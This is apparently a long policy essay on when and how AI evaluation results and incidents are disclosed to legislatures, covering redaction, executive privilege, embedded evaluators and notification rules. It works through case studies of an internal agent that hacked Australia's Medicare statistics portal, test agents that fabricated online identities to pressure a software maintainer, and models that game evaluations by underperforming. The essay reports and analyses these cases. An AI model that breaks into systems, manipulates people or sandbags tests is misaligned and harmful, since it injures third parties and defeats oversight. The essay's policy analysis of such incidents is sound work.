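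A reason for keeping a document from the public usually justifies withholding only part of it from legislators, and sometimes none of it. Officials often treat such a reason as grounds for keeping the document from the legislature too.

### The case for strict secrecy

Waiting is the safer choice when officials aren't sure how dangerous a detail is, because an agency can publish a withheld finding later but can't make a published one secret again. Officials also can't safely judge details one at a time. A score, a test date and a remark about which kind of network failed may each be harmless, but together they may show a skilled attacker where to look.

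Even a score alone has some value to an attacker. A criminal who reads that a model completes a network attack in 3 of 10 runs can calculate that five independent attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and budget accordingly. A foreign intelligence service could use the same score to decide which company's model to steal.

Legislatures are bad at keeping secrets because they have many members, who talk to journalists every day and attract foreign spies. Even careful vetting of recipients doesn't always prevent leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

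Secrecy may also be needed to get any findings at all. Developers mostly admit outside testers by choice, and a developer that expects every bad result to reach hundreds of politicians can offer less access next time. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices, said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

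Legislators can do much of their work without the sensitive details. For example, a member can vote on a bill about AI testing without knowing which command gave access to a network.

The arguments for secrecy are strong for working attack methods, unpatched flaws and models that nobody outside the company has used. They are much weaker for the fact that a test took place, what the testers concluded and what officials did next.

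### Which reasons hold against a legislature

If a report explains how to break into a hospital's network, publishing it endangers the hospital. That justifies withholding the method from the public and from most legislators, since few of them could do anything useful with it, but not hiding from a committee that the method exists or how serious it is. A US advisory board tried to make this distinction in 2011, after two research teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It asked journals to publish the conclusions without the methods, then changed its mind in 2012 after the researchers revised their papers. Experts who agree on the principle may therefore still disagree about whether to withhold a particular passage.

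The danger of disclosing a finding can also disappear quickly. During METR's review of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it, and METR later described it publicly. But a recipe for a biological weapon can't be fixed like a software bug, and may need to stay secret for decades.

Protecting state secrets is a good reason to withhold material from the public. For instance, the National Security Agency might build a test around a software flaw that it also exploits for spying, and publishing the test would reveal the flaw. But Congress funds and oversees the NSA, so members cleared to supervise it have a strong claim to see the result, and usually the test as well.

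Somebody outside the agency should also check that the withheld information needs to be secret. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the US Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash, without any judge reading the report first. The government had argued that the aircraft carried secret equipment. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little, if anything, about that equipment.

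Trade secrets deserve protection from competitors, who might copy a training method or a monitoring system described in an evaluation. This reason seldom covers the finding itself, because a score does not usually reveal the method. American courts have generally not let companies withhold documents from congressional committees as trade secrets, because the courts presume that committees will handle the documents responsibly. A company cannot reasonably insist that a committee never see a training method, though the committee can reasonably promise not to publish it.

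Testers can sometimes do without a company's trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues compared how much auditors gain from seeing a model's inner workings with how much they gain from more queries or computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more for estimating whether small models treated two groups differently, but access to the inner workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another one. A company can therefore offer extra queries instead of its secrets for some tests, but they are a poor substitute when testers need to find out whether the company is cheating.

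Testers have reason to hide a test's exact tasks and answers, mainly from developers, to prevent gaming. A developer might train on the tasks, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web. Models can also game a test themselves by underperforming or acting more cooperatively than they otherwise would, as O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*. A committee adviser who reads the tasks in a secure room creates neither problem, so this reason for secrecy barely applies to a legislature. The adviser could also catch mistakes that outsiders can't see, such as giving models credit for crashing a server, as one benchmark did. Once testers retire a task, they can publish it.

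Internal advice and embarrassing information often appear in the same document but should be treated very differently. The need for frank advice is a good reason to withhold drafts from the public and the legislature for a while, but it doesn't justify withholding test results, such as the number of times a model completed an attack. Embarrassment is no reason to withhold anything from a legislature, which exists partly to find out what a government would rather not discuss. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency".

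An official who withholds a passage to avoid embarrassment will naturally cite a better reason, so a committee should ask for a separate reason for each missing passage rather than one for the whole document. Secrecy can also undermine the policy it is supposed to protect. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies not briefed on the unpublished testing framework might decline to volunteer their models because they knew too little about it.

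### One report, sorted

Suppose that a government institute finds that a model completes a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. A reasonable division of its report would be:

| Part of the report | Public | Committee only | Withheld from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 of 10 runs, and how far the other runs got | Results for each run | Nothing |
| Test conditions | Whether safeguards were on, the token budget, the access given, and whether anyone defended the network | The exact tasks, until testers retire them | State secrets, except from members cleared for them |
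| Attack steps | The general kind of weakness, once owners can protect themselves | Which stages succeeded and how difficult they were | Commands and code that work against real systems |
| Developer's name | From the model's release | Before release | Nothing |
| Government's response | What officials decided, and when | Their reasons, and which defenders they warned | Drafts and personal advice, for a limited time |

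A score should be published with the test conditions, since "3 in 10" means something different with the safeguards off. Publishing both gives attackers little help once the model is on sale, because they can test it themselves. In April, AISI published nearly all of this information for Claude Mythos Preview and named Anthropic, so a government can evidently do this.

Whether the attack steps should be kept secret depends on what they reveal. If the network is artificial and the model used only well-known weaknesses, even the transcripts may be safe to publish. If the model found a new flaw in software that hospitals use, the working exploit code should stay with the testers and the people repairing the software. If someone disputes the score, a committee's technical adviser could inspect the code at the institute.

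Publicly naming the developer before release might alert thieves to a model they didn't know was so capable. The committee still needs the name, because it may want to ask the developer whether it will delay the release. After release, customers need the name too, and keeping it secret mostly protects the developer's sales.

A legislator can use the date of the government's decision to show that officials knew of the danger and waited. Once defenders have taken precautions, the date would not help an attacker. The reasons for the decision may mention systems that are still vulnerable, so the committee might have to keep the reasons confidential for longer.

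### Redactions, annexes and reading rooms

Redaction means blacking out parts of a document and releasing the rest. It is quick, and readers can normally see where something is missing. But a legislator who quotes the visible part in a debate cannot know whether the hidden part contradicts it. For example, the next line might explain that the testers had switched off the safeguards. A minister who has read the whole report can say that the hidden text changes the meaning, and the legislator cannot rebut this. Labelling each gap with the reason for it would help.

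Aggregation combines several results into one. If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and four others fail in all 10 of theirs, a report could correctly state that frontier models succeeded in 6% of runs. A legislator who repeats that figure will understate the most dangerous model's success rate by a factor of five. Aggregation may not protect companies from each other either. When a report combines only two developers' results, each developer can subtract its own to work out the other's, but the legislator can't work out either one.

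Testers can also report each model's results separately but hide the models' names. In 2024 AISI published tests of five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, and found that basic jailbreaks worked on all of them. Because every model had the weakness, an MP could call for better safeguards across the industry without knowing the models' real names. If only Purple had failed, the MP would not have known which company to summon.

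Victims' names can also be kept secret. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI lets organisations affected by its incidents choose whether to be named, and publishes only a general account if they decline. This is considerate to a company that has just suffered a break-in, but a legislator may not learn, for example, that the victim was a hospital in their constituency.

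A public report with a classified annex is easier to follow than a redacted report, because the public part can be written as a complete account. But officials can put the decisive evidence in the annex. When Congress published its inquiry into the September 11 attacks in 2003, the government kept secret 28 pages about possible Saudi support for the hijackers. Members of Congress could read those pages in a secure room, and several campaigned for their release, but they couldn't quote them to make their case until the government released most of the text in 2016.

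In a reading room, legislators can see a document but not take it away. Germany opened one in 2016 for members of parliament to read drafts of a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States. They could read for two hours at a time, without phones or copies, and had to keep the contents confidential. In one two-hour visit, a legislator would have 36 seconds for each page of a 200-page evaluation. They may also misunderstand a score and not find out, because they cannot show the page to an expert. Letting in a cleared adviser and keeping the legislator's notes in the room between visits would solve much of this problem.

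For most AI findings, the public report with an annex seems the best of these methods, provided the public part includes the score, the conditions and the main conclusion. A legislator could then argue from the public part without pretending not to know something.

### Executive privilege

An American president may claim executive privilege, a right to keep some communications from Congress and the courts that the Constitution doesn't mention. In United States v. Nixon (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that the privilege exists but ordered President Nixon to hand over White House tapes for a criminal trial. Earlier that year, an appeals court had refused a Senate committee's request for some of his tapes because the committee had not shown that they were "demonstrably critical" to its work. Prosecutors may therefore find it easier than Congress to obtain a president's communications.

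The strength of the privilege depends on who wrote a document and for whom. Communications with the president or close White House advisers get the most protection, which can cover a whole document, including its facts. Advice within an agency gets less, and the agency must usually release facts it can separate from the advice. In a 1997 case about a grand jury subpoena, an appeals court extended the stronger protection to White House advisers and their staff but not to staff in other agencies. The court expressly left open how this would apply to Congress.

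Under the plan to move senior CAISSI officials to the White House, an evaluation score could end up in a memo for the president's advisers, where it would be easier to withhold than in a Commerce Department record. Congress cannot abolish a constitutional privilege by statute, but it could require testers to finish a factual report before anyone writes advice about it. The privilege would be much harder to apply to that report.

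Officials can also weaken a claim of privilege by publicly discussing the material it covers. In 2012 President Obama claimed privilege over Justice Department documents about a failed operation against gun traffickers. In January 2016 a judge ordered the department to produce many of them because it had already made their substance public. A White House that publicly describes a reassuring test of a frontier model may have trouble withholding the rest of the results from a congressional committee. But after a wait of more than three years, those results would be nearly useless.

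### What members can say aloud

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from legal liability for what they say during legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the clause protected him and an aide who helped with the meeting, but did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

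A member could therefore announce a classified score on the House floor without facing prosecution, but giving the same score to a newspaper would be much riskier. The court has also held that the clause doesn't cover press releases and newsletters, so a developer might be able to sue over a trade secret revealed in a press release but not over the same secret revealed in a floor speech.

Members rarely use this freedom, because their colleagues can still punish them. Either chamber may expel a member, and party leaders can take away a committee seat. The executive can also start sharing much less information. Ron Wyden could have read out the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act in 2011, but he might have lost his seat on the committee where he had learned about it.

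The congressional intelligence committees can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide. The House committee did this in February 2018, publishing a Republican memo about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, with President Trump's approval. Democrats on the committee considered the memo misleading, but their reply came out about three weeks later, with redactions. Because the majority decides what to release, it can publish only the alarming findings of an evaluation or only the reassuring ones. Requiring the minority's response to come out on the same day would make selective release less tempting.

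British MPs and peers have similar protection under the Bill of Rights of 1689. In 2018 a court order prevented a newspaper from identifying the businessman Sir Philip Green in a report of allegations against him, but Lord Hain named him in the House of Lords. An MP could use the same protection to name a developer whose contract with an evaluator required silence.

### Assigning information by recipient

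A law or contract can specify who receives each kind of information, rather than just whether a finding is secret. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only government should receive details of how developers train their models, including training runs still in progress. Information about evaluation results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses would go to government, independent experts and other developers. To receive this material, a developer would have to contribute its own.

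Under the proposal, government recipients should have good security, technical competence, the authority to act and independence. Its American examples are all executive or regulatory bodies, such as the Commerce Department's testing unit and the Federal Trade Commission. A congressional committee would do well on authority and independence, but badly on technical competence unless it hired staff. The proposal doesn't exclude legislatures, but it doesn't give them a role.

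The paper proposes sharing evaluation results with competing developers, even though several of its contributors worked at Google DeepMind. If a company's rivals can read that its model completed a network attack in 3 of 10 runs, trade secrecy is a poor reason to keep the result from a legislative committee. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. A technique for controlling a model can be both a safety measure, which they would share with other developers, and a valuable capability, which they would withhold.

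Hurel and colleagues, who work with the British defence think tank RUSI, consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of seven kinds of access that an outside evaluator might get. Google supported the work. They rated the ability to alter a model's internal workings as the most dangerous, and evaluation results as among the least dangerous overall. This suggests that the findings a legislature asks for are much safer to share than the model access an evaluator asks for.

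They also rated accidental exposure a high risk for evaluation results, which may show an attacker a model's known weaknesses and defences. The ratings are only indicative, and the study didn't cover access by government regulators or legislators. But the recommended precautions would suit a committee, which could give people only what they need, log who reads it, and end their access automatically when the work is over.

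RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats access to models separately for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. Legislators are missing from that list as well. They don't need access to unreleased models, but they do need the findings, and a drafter working from such lists could easily forget that.

### Who edits an independent review

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can examine how a developer uses and controls its own models, which testers without such access mostly cannot. Embedded evaluators also see far more trade secrets, so they and their hosts soon disagreed about what the evaluators could publish.

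*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. It warns that stating only that a review took place can give false reassurance, because people may assume that a company that let evaluators in must have passed. It recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct errors and redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it makes the company look bad. Evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

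The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fell short of this. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Evaluators go inside a company to see non-public information, so OpenAI could redact almost everything they might find. Goyal and colleagues add that the three investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. These limits could keep information out of the findings without any redaction.

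Reuters reports that the review grew from a planned two days to six, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they noticed gaps. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got.

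Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

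A company with the right to approve the whole report can withhold approval until the evaluator softens the conclusion, and nobody outside will see that anything changed. A right to redact gives it less control, because it has to identify a passage and, under good rules, give a reason. Anthropic may reasonably worry that an inexperienced evaluator will misunderstand its systems, but it could correct errors without a veto.

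The companies' other worries are reasonable. An evaluator might take one laboratory's methods to another, and may need to see what a company considers its most valuable property in order to judge a risk. The companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two laboratories at once. The ban would protect trade secrets without changing what the evaluators report, but constant observation would make it harder for staff to speak frankly.

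More than 200 researchers signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to control their own findings. The accord that President Trump and technology executives signed that month includes independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work, so contracts will determine that for now. OpenAI also said that month that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves", according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). A contract that lets a company redact anything non-public is hard to reconcile with that statement.

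*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which dangerous details to remove. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any major disagreement. This would take the decision away from the company, which has the most to lose, but it would work only if the company neither chose nor paid the reviewer.

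Legislatures have little part in any of these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could eventually send a "largely unredacted report" to a government body if a company's management and board fail to deal with a serious danger. They concede that this may be hard to agree on while reviews are voluntary, and they don't mention sending the report to a legislative committee.

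Congress could subpoena an evaluator, and a confidentiality agreement alone would not be a valid reason to refuse. But security rules may forbid evaluators to take copies off the premises or require them to delete their notes, which would leave a committee little evidence to collect. California already requires large developers to keep unredacted versions of their own published documents for five years. Extending that duty to outside evaluators' reports, and to a list of every redaction and the reason for it, would preserve the evidence while keeping secrets from the legislature until a committee had grounds to request them.

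## When legislatures should be told

Even an unredacted report is of little use to a legislature if it arrives after the decision it could have influenced. A law can require disclosure before a planned release, after an incident, when a model crosses a capability threshold, or on fixed dates.

| Trigger | What a legislature can still influence | How reliable the finding is by then |
|---|---|---|
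| Fixed calendar | Budgets, general rules and future testing | Well checked, but often months old |
| Capability threshold crossed | Security, internal use and the terms of any release | Often preliminary, and based on the developer's own tests |
| Planned release | Who gets access, with which safeguards, and perhaps when | Good, if testers had the version that customers will use |
| Incident | Repairs, investigations and rules to prevent a repeat | The event is usually certain, but its cause and extent are not |

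The U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* sets a typical calendar duty, requiring the president to send Congress a report within 60 days after the end of each quarter. Congress might not hear until 29 November about something that happened on 1 July. But officials don't get to decide whether events are important enough to warrant a report, and a missing report is easy to notice. Calendar duties therefore suit routine information, such as a list of the models a government has tested.

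A threshold report can arrive while the developer is still improving its security and before it has promised customers a release date. But it can be hard to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Competent testers could argue for weeks about what counts as "many" or "hardened". Requiring a report once a developer cannot rule out the capability, rather than once it is sure the model has it, will produce earlier reports but more false alarms. Under either rule, a developer could delay the report by delaying the test, so the law would also have to specify when testing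 must happen.

If legislatures are told before a release, the evidence is better but the company's plans are harder to change. A law that required notice only then would also not cover models that a company runs only internally. It would not have covered the unreleased model that, according to Fortune (2026), played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in and has since been deactivated by OpenAI.

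### Astra in the August recess

OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evaluations were only a few days old, and the company called them preliminary. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to have government agencies test the model. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described the evidence as "preliminary". It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning but only two days after confirming the rating.

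Congress was away for most of the 27 days. The House had left on 23 July, according to ASA's *This Week in Congress* (2026). The Senate was still working on Saturday 8 August, but Senate Democrats' *Schedule for Pro Forma Sessions and Monday September 14, 2026* (2026) shows only pro forma sessions from then until 14 September, in which one senator usually opens and closes the chamber within minutes. The House came back for a single week, which Roll Call's *House unveils 2026 calendar as election year nears* (2025) had listed as 31 August to 3 September. The Senate had a day or two to respond at the start of the 27 days, and the House had four at the end. On 14 September, both chambers were in Washington together for the first time since 23 July, according to ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026).

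During a recess, committee staff can still request a briefing and a chair can still write a letter, but passing legislation is much harder. When the House returned, its main task was to approve a funding bill that the Senate had already passed, according to CBS News' *House returns with vote expected on Senate bill to prevent government shutdown*. Adding a condition about AI would have sent the bill back to the Senate, which was away until after Astra's release. Congress probably would not have passed a law on Astra in 27 days anyway, but it could have questioned OpenAI in public about access and safeguards.

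The questions would have been much better informed on 1 September than on 7 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer hosting it.

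OpenAI also used the time to measure its safeguards. When it tested attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, but a committee could have asked about the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, whereas on 7 August it could have asked only about the company's plans.

### Medicare and the 109 days

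In June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual public safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It was 18 June in California and early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The agent read program files and settings, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. A parliamentary committee questioned the company 109 days later:

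| What was happening | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew, but had not told the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The government had been notified, but the public had not | 10 to 24 September | 14 |
| The public knew, and the hearing was still to come | 24 September to 6 October | 12 |

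OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, so it may have known slightly earlier. The company then emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages that the government gave parliament on 23 November, after a senator requested them.

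Officials first rated the breach's impact "low", and a briefing for the responsible minister identified no regulatory implications. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The government also set up a task force. If a law had required officials to tell parliament only about serious incidents, they could reasonably have decided on 15 September that this one didn't qualify. A factual trigger, such as unauthorised access to a government system, would have left less to their judgement.

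The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, so both the agency and the company had an interest in controlling the timing. But government officials also moved faster because they expected public questions. A member of the minister's staff suggested advising the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. It had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South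 Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, and that Kwon credited this quick notice to new monitoring during tests.

### A week at AISI

AISI published an account of its own incident much sooner. Agents in a cyber test began targeting real people and organisations on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the test within an hour of the alert. It published its findings on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

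AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI published these counts while acknowledging that it could not yet say whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world, or how likely they were to act this way elsewhere.

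This suggests that a tester can produce a useful account in a week, even when it has to admit mistakes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its job was easier than OpenAI's, though, because it caught the behaviour within days and already knew which test to examine. AISI notified the software platform GitHub before publishing, but does not mention giving any parliamentary committee advance notice. Parliament was in summer recess at the time.

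### Three American precedents

Three laws already specify when the president must notify Congress of fast or secret decisions. They differ most in what happens if Congress does nothing.

| | Covert action | Armed hostilities | Major arms sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal notice | Before the operation starts | Within 48 hours of the start | 30 days before the final step, or 15 for close allies |
| If Congress does nothing | The operation continues | It must end after 60 days, or 90 in some cases | The sale goes ahead |
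| How Congress can stop it | Refuse the money | Refuse authorisation | Pass a law, over a veto if necessary |
| Main way to weaken the duty | Tell only a few leaders, or notify late | Deny that "hostilities" have begun | Declare an emergency |

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president must approve it in a written "finding", which is unrelated to an evaluation finding. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires him to report the finding to the intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to the Gang of Eight. He must then give written reasons, send the other committee members a general description, and, within 180 days, either give them access to the finding or restate his reasons for limiting it. If he gives no advance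 notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Members cannot veto the operation, but they can object privately, demand documents or try to cut its funding. Presidents have exploited the vague deadline. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress, which learned of them ten months later after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) notes that officials give some notifications orally, with no written record or note-taking, which can leave little to check afterwards. It also says that the duty to report covert action extends to cyber capabilities. If the government secretly used a frontier model to sabotage a foreign network, it would have to tell the committees, but this duty doesn't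 cover a test showing that the model could do it.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to both chambers of Congress within 48 hours of American forces entering hostilities without a declaration of war. The report must cover the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope of the operation. The operation must end within 60 days unless Congress authorises or extends it, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. The 60 days begin when the report is due, so a president cannot delay them simply by failing to report.

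In practice, presidents have found other ways to avoid the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. They usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the resolution, without conceding that the limit applies. In 2011 President Obama argued that American air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities". Congress has seldom challenged such moves. In December 2018 the Senate passed a resolution to withdraw forces from the war in Yemen, the first of its kind to pass under a fast-track procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Both chambers passed another in 2019, but President Trump vetoed it.

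The administration must formally notify Congress 30 calendar days before it can take the final step in a large arms sale (Kerr, 2021). For commercial exports to countries other than close allies, this rule covers major equipment worth at least $14 million and other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The president can waive the wait by declaring, with a justification, that national security requires an immediate sale. President Trump did so in May 2019 for sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed resolutions against some of the sales but could not override his vetoes.

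None of these laws fits a privately owned model neatly. The president knows about a covert action because he approved it, and the government can stop its own operation. But OpenAI knew about Astra's capabilities before the government did, and American law does not require the president's permission for an ordinary release. A duty to notify Congress modelled on these laws would have to apply to the developer too, or Congress would hear only about models the executive already knew about.

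Arms exports are the closest match, because a private company may make the weapon and seek a licence to sell it. But an arms buyer may wait years for delivery, which gives Congress time to act after the formal notice period ends. An AI developer can give millions of customers access to a model in a day. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can withdraw access, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

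### Is an uncertain warning worth having?

Early notice is valuable only if legislators can use the extra time and enough of the warnings are correct. Suppose that acting on a correct early warning prevents 100 units of harm, waiting for confirmation leaves time to prevent only 30, and responding to a false alarm causes 20. If 40% of warnings are correct, acting early prevents a net 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28 units of harm on average, compared with 0.4 × 30 = 12 for waiting. If only 10% are correct, acting early adds a net 8 units of harm on average, while waiting prevents 3. With these figures, acting early is better when more than about 22% of warnings are correct.

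A committee can reserve a hearing date, find a technical adviser and write down its questions without treating an uncertain warning as proof. Little is lost if the warning proves wrong, so early notice is worthwhile even when few warnings are correct. But OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a committee that received a separate urgent warning for each might soon stop reading them. The law should therefore limit urgent warnings to serious categories and leave the rest to a periodic list.

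Leaks are a stronger objection, because an early warning may reach thieves before the developer's security is ready. OpenAI accepted that risk with Astra by telling the public on 7 August. The Medicare portal was different because the flaw remained open for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Services Australia needed the technical details immediately, but a committee needed to know only that an AI agent had entered a government system. The committee could have waited to learn the method until the portal was safe.

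### A short warning, then a full report

A law can combine early and late notice. Under one possible two-stage rule, a developer would send a short warning within three days of deciding that it could not rule out a listed dangerous capability, or of learning that its agents had broken into someone else's system. In the warning, the developer would name the model, describe what had happened, and list what it did not yet know. It would send the warning to the responsible agency and, at the same time, to the chair and senior opposition member of a named committee.

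The developer would follow up with a full report within 30 days of discovering an incident. For a dangerous capability, it would send the full report once it had reached a conclusion, and at least 14 days before release.

| | What happened | Under the two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Astra: first warning | 7 August | By 9 August |
| Astra: conclusion on Critical capability | 1 September, two days before release | 1 September, with release on 15 September at the earliest |
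| Medicare: warning to the government | 10 September | By 15 August |
| Medicare: parliament can know | 24 September | By 15 August |
| Medicare: full report due | No fixed deadline | By 11 September |

For Astra, the short warning would have added little, since OpenAI made a public announcement within a day. The full report would have made more difference. If OpenAI had reached its conclusion on the same date, the release would have moved from 3 September to 15 September, the day after both chambers returned. A committee could have spent two weeks reading the test conditions and then questioned OpenAI before the release.

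Over those 12 days, OpenAI would have lost sales, and defenders would have had to wait for a model that finds flaws. To keep the original date, OpenAI would have had to send the full report by 20 August, two days after it called its evidence preliminary. The law could let a developer give vetted defenders earlier access if the developer sent the committee a written justification. Congress should expect developers and officials to stretch that exception, as presidents have stretched theirs, and should make the exception expire quickly.

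Under the rule, the government would have heard about the Medicare case 26 days earlier, and parliament 40 days earlier. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email. If it had acted as quickly after the earlier notice, the portal would have been offline around 20 August instead of 15 September, and a named contact might have saved another day or two. OpenAI's first message arrived one day before the rule would have required its full report.

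Australia would need its own version of this law, because a duty to notify Congress would not help the Australian Parliament. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the October inquiry they would welcome. Parliament will receive those reports directly only if the law names it as a recipient.

Recesses need a rule as well. If a war report arrives while Congress has adjourned for more than three days, the War Powers Resolution allows the leaders of the two chambers to ask the president to recall Congress. They must ask if 30% of each chamber's members petition for it. Copying this clause for AI could fail in August. In 2026 the Senate's pro forma sessions never left more than three clear days between them, so the Senate was arguably not adjourned for long enough to trigger the clause. It would be safer to let the named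 committee meet remotely during a recess, and to have any waiting period count only days when both chambers are holding votes. The waiting period would also need a maximum length. Without one, Astra's release could have been delayed well into the autumn of 2026, because the House was due to leave again after the week of 14 September.

The two-stage rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. A deadline that runs from discovery can even give a company a reason not to look for breaches. The law would therefore have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests, keep the logs, and search old logs on a fixed schedule.
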